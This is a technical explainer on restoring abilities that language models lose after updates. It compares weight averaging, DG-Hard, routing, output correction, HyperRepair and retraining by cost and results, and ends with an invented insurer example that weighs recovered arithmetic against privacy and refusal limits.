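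### When the old version's faults come back

An update may have been made to fix something the old version did wrong. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to stop recommending dangerous drug doses. If it later averages the weights of the old and new versions to recover lost arithmetic ability, it also shrinks the correction. Farn and colleagues warn that merging can bring in biases and unsafe behaviour from the original model, but they did not test for this.

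DG-Hard could also bring back old harmful answers, because it discards an update's weak directions, and a narrow safety correction inside a large update might be one of them. SPECTRA is less likely to do this because it takes only a direction from the old version, but it could strengthen old over-refusals.

No published study appears to have tested whether restoring a lost capability brings back a known safety fault that the update had fixed. The closest evidence comes from averaging models from before and after training on human preferences. Yong Lin's team, in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), found that averaging restored earlier skills but lowered the reward score, which measures how well answers match those preferences. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) reports the same trade-off. In both cases, the repair undid part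 of what the update was meant to achieve. But the reward score covers helpfulness and style as well as safety, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model became less safe.

Two results above are also small examples of improvements from fine-tuning being lost after restoration. Fine-tuning had incidentally reduced over-refusal in the three Llama models, and DG-Hard reversed between a third and three-quarters of that reduction. Tool-use training had lowered Qwen's harm rate from 9.1% to 8.1%, and it rose to 9.4% after averaging. That rise is only about four of HEx-PHI's 330 requests per run, too few to establish that averaging caused it.

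### What the safety tests leave out

Most of these tests send a model one harmful request in English and check the answer. They don't show whether a repaired model stays safe over a long conversation, in another language, or when it can run programs and send messages. They also don't measure other safety behaviour, such as honesty, protecting private information or resisting flattery. The repaired models in the tables above had at most nine billion weights.

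Farn and colleagues did not test resistance to deliberate attacks. Chhabra and colleagues tested SPECTRA against several known attacks and expect that someone could design new ones to get around it.

A broken model can look safe because incoherent answers are rarely harmful. Djuhera and colleagues tried choosing which layers to merge by how much each layer had changed. In Llama 3.1, this lowered the harm rate from 28.3% to 17.4%, but it also lowered GSM8K accuracy to 42.1%, compared with 73.8% for the original model.

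## Choosing a repair, its costs, and the alternatives

Repairs that leave the weights unchanged are the easiest to reverse. Developers can remove a new prompt, or a rule that sends some requests to the old version, at any time and restore the updated model exactly. Changing the weights makes sense when these options fail or make each request too expensive.

### A decision procedure

1. **Confirm the loss.** Rerun the failed items with a different prompt, a longer answer limit and a scoring program that accepts other formats. If the old score returns, fix the prompt or the scoring and leave the weights as they are.
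2. **Check the access.** People who reach a model only through a programming interface can change the prompt, or keep using the old version while the provider still offers it. The updated weights alone allow fact editing, output correction and retraining. Averaging, filtering and copying also need the old weights, with matching matrices, tokenizers and configuration files.
3. **Check the drift.** Average the two versions at α = 0.5 and read some answers. If they are incoherent, the realistic options are routing and retraining.
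4. **Match the repair to the loss**, as in the table below.

| What the update damaged | Try first | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format or length | A new prompt | Averaging with a small share of the old version |
| A short list of facts | Editing them in one batch | Training on those facts |
| Many facts at once | Averaging | Subtracting the shared direction |
| A skill, such as arithmetic | Averaging at several values of α, and DG-Hard | Routing, or a short retraining |
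| A customisation, after a new base model | Adding the old fine-tuning difference | Fine-tuning again |
| Refusals | Averaging, with safety tests among the selection items | SPECTRA, or training on a few safety examples |

No experiment has shown that copying modules, layers or channels restores a damaged ability better than well-tuned averaging, so copying is not a first choice for any of these losses.

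The kind of training used for an update gives an early hint of how far the model has drifted. Jin and colleagues compared activations in related models. Channels in Qwen's math model, which had undergone heavy continued pretraining, typically differed from those in the general model by about 1, and by about 1,000 at most. Channels in Llama 2 and its ordinary fine-tunes typically differed by about 0.1, and by about 10 at most. Standard merging recovered little in the Qwen models but matched ACT, Jin and colleagues' channel-copying method, in the Llama models. Activation scales vary between model families, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

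### What each method costs

The times below come from the experiments in this and earlier sections, which used different models and hardware. A weight usually takes up two bytes, so a model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 GB.

| Method | Data | Computation | Settings to search | Memory | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | None | Minutes | α | One pair of matrices at a time | Incoherent text after large drift |
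| DG-Hard | None | At most 3 minutes for 3 to 4 billion weights | None, or the threshold | About twice the model | New losses on undamaged tests |
| Pruning (FAPM) | None | Minutes | Share to prune | One pair of matrices at a time | Reverts the update's gains |
| Copying modules or layers | Task inputs | Forward passes through both versions | Which modules, and how many | One model at a time | Mismatch with neighbouring parts |
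| Copying channels (ACT) | 1,500 examples per ability | Forward passes through both versions | Share of channels, λ | One model at a time | Small recovery |
| Adding an old fine-tuning difference | None | About 30 seconds for 7 billion weights | Multiplier | 29 GB in PortLLM's test | Overwrites the new base's gains |
| Fact editing (MEMIT) | List of facts, sample text | About 3 seconds per fact | Layers, λ | One model plus key statistics | Rephrased questions, many edits |
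| Routing | Questions with known answers | Some or all requests run twice | Rule, share to route | Both models, permanently | Loses correct new answers |
| Output correction | About a million tokens of text | About an A100-hour per pair | Number of tokens to adjust | One model | Small recovery |
| HyperRepair | Labelled examples, then 150 prompts per repair | 16,500 training steps, then under a minute per repair | Training settings | Model plus 0.13% | Needs source models for each base |
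| Short retraining | Examples of the lost ability | About 2 hours per run for ACT | Learning rate, data mix, length | About 16 bytes per weight | New losses |

Abro and Tahir timed DG-Hard on one 80 GB A100 GPU. They expect it to take hours on a model with about a trillion weights. Retraining needs far more memory than any weight repair because it also stores gradients and Adam's running averages. At 16 bytes per weight, retraining a model with seven billion weights needs about 112 GB, not counting activations.

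Testing usually takes longer than the repair. Abro and Tahir's nine outside tests contain 11,059 items, so comparing nine values of α on all of them requires about 100,000 answers. If a GPU generates 5,000 tokens a second across many parallel requests and each answer takes 300 tokens, testing one DG-Hard model takes 11 minutes, after 3 minutes of filtering, while the search over α takes an hour and 40 minutes. With a reasoning model that generates 5,000 tokens per answer, the same search takes 28 hours.

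Methods with two settings take more work to tune. Testing all of ACT's roughly 250 combinations of settings on its final tests, which have about 4,500 items, would require more than a million answers.

A staged search tests nine candidates on 500 selection items each, then runs the full set of tests on the best two. This takes about 27,000 answers instead of 100,000. The first stage should test the trained task as well as the damaged one.

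### Changing the prompt

Changing the prompt can change a score as much as many updates do. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 40.8% of 200 GSM8K problems from the bare question, 59.0% with a trigger phrase added and 67.4% with sixteen worked solutions. No update had damaged this model, so the result shows only how much of a model's ability a prompt can hide or bring out. Palit and colleagues cite some direct evidence from Suhas Kotha and colleagues, who restored capabilities lost in fine-tuning by using a different prompt.

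Worked examples don't always help, and may have contributed to the medical Qwen model's score of 1.1% on GSM8K. It is worth separately testing a bare question, a short instruction and a few worked examples.

Longer prompts also require more computation on every request. If each worked solution takes 150 tokens, sixteen of them add 2,400. Products for which this is too much could use a change to the weights instead. In the Qwen experiment, a model with a weight change that took the place of the trigger phrase solved 59.1% of the problems when given only the question.

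### Sending requests to the old version

Developers can also keep both versions running. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes research on choosing between the old and new predictions, or combining them, for each item.

The simplest way to route questions is by topic. If a router sent every arithmetic question from the medical model to its old version, GSM8K accuracy would return to 93.0%, compared with 85.9% for averaging, and the medical gain would remain. But the updated model solves only 1.1% of the arithmetic questions that the router misses. If the router caught 90% of them, accuracy would be 0.9 × 93.0 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 83.8%, which is below averaging. It would have to catch more than 92% to beat averaging.

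Routing is harder when the losses have no common topic. Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version, and the only clear gain was about three of the 164 problems on HumanEval. After the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, routing by token-level divergence corrected 12 answers on GSM8K but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, so it must have replaced about 16 correct new answers with wrong old ones. After the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, routing by likelihood drift corrected 8 answers on MBPP, a programming test, but lost about as many correct ones.

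The better the update, the more accuracy is lost by wrongly sending requests back to the old model. Qwen2.5 was 9.2 points more accurate than Qwen2 on GSM8K, so sending a random 10% of requests back to Qwen2 would lower accuracy by about 0.9 points.

The HumanEval result also takes more compute than a 10% budget suggests. The rule chooses by comparing the two versions on the old version's answer, so the old version has to answer every request first.

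### Correcting output probabilities

An update might make a model favour some tokens too much, or make it too confident in general. A fixed correction to its output probabilities could then undo some of the loss. Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, tested this on 14 pairs of models with one to seven billion weights. If z is the score that a model gives a token, the corrected probability is proportional to:

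exp(z / T + b)

T is a temperature shared by all tokens, and a value above 1 spreads the probability more evenly. Each of the 4,096 most frequent tokens has its own bonus or penalty, b, which is zero for all other tokens. Yang fitted T and the b values on about a million tokens of web text and measured the error on other web documents.

Fitting a correction to a particular kind of text can improve any model, including the old version. Yang therefore corrected both versions and counted as recovery only the amount by which the updated version improved more than the old one. In one simulation, omitting this comparison would have raised the apparent recovery from 30% to 47%.

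The table shows five of the pairs, with error in nats per token. An increase of 0.354 means the model's typical probability for the actual next token is about 30% lower than before.

| Update | Increase in error | Recovered with b alone | Recovered with b and T |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B to Instruct | 0.354 | 3.9% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Instruct | 0.050 | 9.8% | 28.8% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B to Instruct | 0.114 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
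| Qwen2.5 7B to Coder | 0.135 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Math | 0.485 | 0.4% | 1.3% |

No pair recovered more than OLMo 2 7B Instruct, and the math models, which had lost the most, recovered almost nothing. In another simulation, Yang damaged a model with random noise, and the same correction recovered 29% of the loss, so we cannot conclude even from the higher figures that the updates mainly shifted the output probabilities.

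The benefit for question answering is probably smaller still, though Yang did not test it. Dividing every score by the same T leaves their order unchanged, so temperature alone can't change any answer if the model always writes its most probable token. This correction is better suited to applications that use the probabilities themselves, such as ranking documents by the probability the model assigns them.

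### HyperRepair's side network

HyperRepair, from Tang and colleagues, also leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged, but its correction depends on the request. A small side network with six layers reads the main model's internal state at six depths and calculates a correction to the last layer's output, h:

h(repaired) = h + g × correction

The gate, g, is a number between 0 and 1 that the side network calculates from the prompt. Training pushes g towards 1 on general prompts and towards 0 on prompts from the fine-tuned task. When g is 0, the model gives exactly its fine-tuned predictions. The design works like a router, except that intermediate values of g allow a partial switch, and it needs only one full model.

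A second network generates the side network's weights from a "fingerprint" of the damaged model. For each layer, the fingerprint records how far and in which direction fine-tuning moved the average activation on 150 general prompts.

Tang and colleagues fine-tuned two base models with LoRA on 12 tasks. Their main comparison covers three tasks they kept out of the generator's training: classifying contract clauses, recognising requests to a voice assistant, and answering questions about a passage that require arithmetic. The table shows average scores on 15 general tests. The fine-tuned, base and Llama FAPM averages are calculated from the paper's individual scores.

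| Model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 63.3 | 57.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 54.0 | 45.3 |
| FAPM | 57.0 | 46.6 |
| HyperRepair | 61.2 | 51.2 |

Models repaired with HyperRepair kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' average score on the trained tasks. They also reached 93.4% of the base models' general score, up from 82% before repair. By the usual recovery formula, HyperRepair restored 77% of the lost general score in Qwen and 51% in Llama.

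Some of that is new learning, because the side networks and the generator train on labelled examples from the training sets of the same 15 tests, or from similar data. On ARC-Challenge, the Qwen model scored 51.4% before fine-tuning on passages, 59.9% after it and 70.4% with HyperRepair. Fine-tuning had not lowered the score, so the extra points came from the side network's training. The comparison with FAPM is uneven because FAPM uses no examples. The main comparison also leaves out weight averaging and DG-Hard.

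The fingerprint matters less than one would expect from the design. When Tang and colleagues gave all three Qwen models the same side network, the general score fell by 2.2 points, so the shared network provided about two-thirds of the improvement.

Generating a repair takes less than a minute on one A100, but preparing the generator takes much longer. For each base model, someone must fine-tune nine source models, train a side network for each (1,500 steps apiece), and train the generator for another 3,000 steps. That could be worthwhile for a company that fine-tunes the same base model for many customers. For a single damaged model, training one side network directly takes a tenth as many steps.

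### Comparing with a short retraining

When examples of the lost ability are available, it is worth comparing weight repairs with a short retraining. Jin and colleagues compared ACT with retraining the Qwen math model for one pass over about 33,000 examples, half mathematics and half science, in 11 languages. One run took about two hours. As before, the general model counts as the old version.

| Method | Mathematics | Science | Preservation | Recovery |
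|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math model, unrepaired | 88.2% | 12.3% | 100% | 0% |
| ACT alone | 87.4% | 16.0% | 92% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 81.2% | 16.7% | 31% | 33% |
| Task arithmetic, then fine-tuning | 84.0% | 17.1% | 59% | 36% |
| DARE, then fine-tuning | 81.8% | 17.4% | 37% | 39% |
| ACT, then fine-tuning | 85.0% | 19.2% | 69% | 52% |

Fine-tuning alone removed more than two-thirds of the math model's advantage, even though half the training examples were math problems. Most of the loss was in Chinese, where accuracy fell from 84.0% to 74.8%. Applying ACT before fine-tuning gave better results in both subjects than fine-tuning alone, so the two approaches can be used together.

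This evidence is limited. The science gains may again come from more readable answers. In addition, Jin and colleagues searched for good ACT settings but report only one learning rate for fine-tuning, and a lower rate might have preserved more mathematical ability.

Retraining can be very efficient when the update has only hidden an ability. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with ten safety examples, and Zheng and colleagues recovered thousands of facts by training on other facts of the same kind. With a few dozen suitable examples, a brief training run may take less time than testing nine averages. Developers can also prevent some negative flips during the update itself through distillation, which trains the new model to match the old one's outputs.

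### Accepting or rejecting a repair

In an invented example, an insurer fine-tunes an open model to answer questions about claims. The updated version gets better at claims and reading but worse at adding up invoices. It also discloses customers' private data much less often, an improvement the insurer wants to keep.

Before building any repairs, the insurer sets these limits:

- The repair must recover at least 70% of the lost arithmetic.
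- It must preserve at least 90% of the gain on claims.
- Reading and general knowledge may each fall by at most two points from the updated version.
- The disclosure rate may rise by at most one point, and refusals of safe requests by at most two.

It then divides its questions into selection items and test items. Each group has 1,000 questions for each of the four abilities, 400 attempts to obtain private data and 250 safe requests. The table shows the results on the selection items, in percent.

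| Version | Arithmetic | Claims | Reading | Knowledge | Data disclosed | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 84.0 | 61.0 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| Updated | 64.0 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 67.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| **Limit** | at least 78.0 | at least 79.0 | at least 76.0 | at least 65.0 | at most 2.0 | at most 6.0 |
| α = 0.8 | 74.0 | 80.5 | 77.5 | 67.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| α = 0.7 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 77.0 | 66.5 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
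| α = 0.6 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 76.0 | 66.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| DG-Hard | 80.5 | 80.5 | 71.0 | 66.5 | 2.0 | 4.4 |

Only the average at α = 0.7 meets every limit. At 0.8, it recovers too little arithmetic. At 0.6, it recovers the most, but it loses too much of the claims training and brings back some of the old privacy fault. DG-Hard has the best balance of arithmetic and claims but fails on reading, a failure that testing only the damaged skill would have missed.

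The insurer runs the old version, the updated version and the α = 0.7 average on the test items. Arithmetic accuracy is 83.0% for the old version, 64.5% for the updated version and 77.9% for the average, so the repair recovers 72% of the lost accuracy, slightly below the 75% on the selection items. On claims, the scores are 60.5%, 80.0% and 78.6% in the same order, so the repair preserves 93% of the update's gain. The other results are also within their limits, so the repair passes. The procedure has taken about 42,000 answers.

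The privacy result is the least certain. The test allows up to eight disclosures in 400 attempts, so a model with a true disclosure rate of 3% would have about a 15% chance of passing. For a fault this serious, the insurer should use more attempts or a stricter limit.

Before releasing the repaired model, the insurer saves the updated version's weights, tokenizer, configuration and prompt template. It sends the repaired model 5% of requests at first and watches for complaints about claims, arithmetic and privacy. If complaints about any of these get worse, it switches all requests back to the saved copy. Any replacement repair then needs new test items, because the insurer has already seen results on the current ones and could end up choosing a repair that suits those items.
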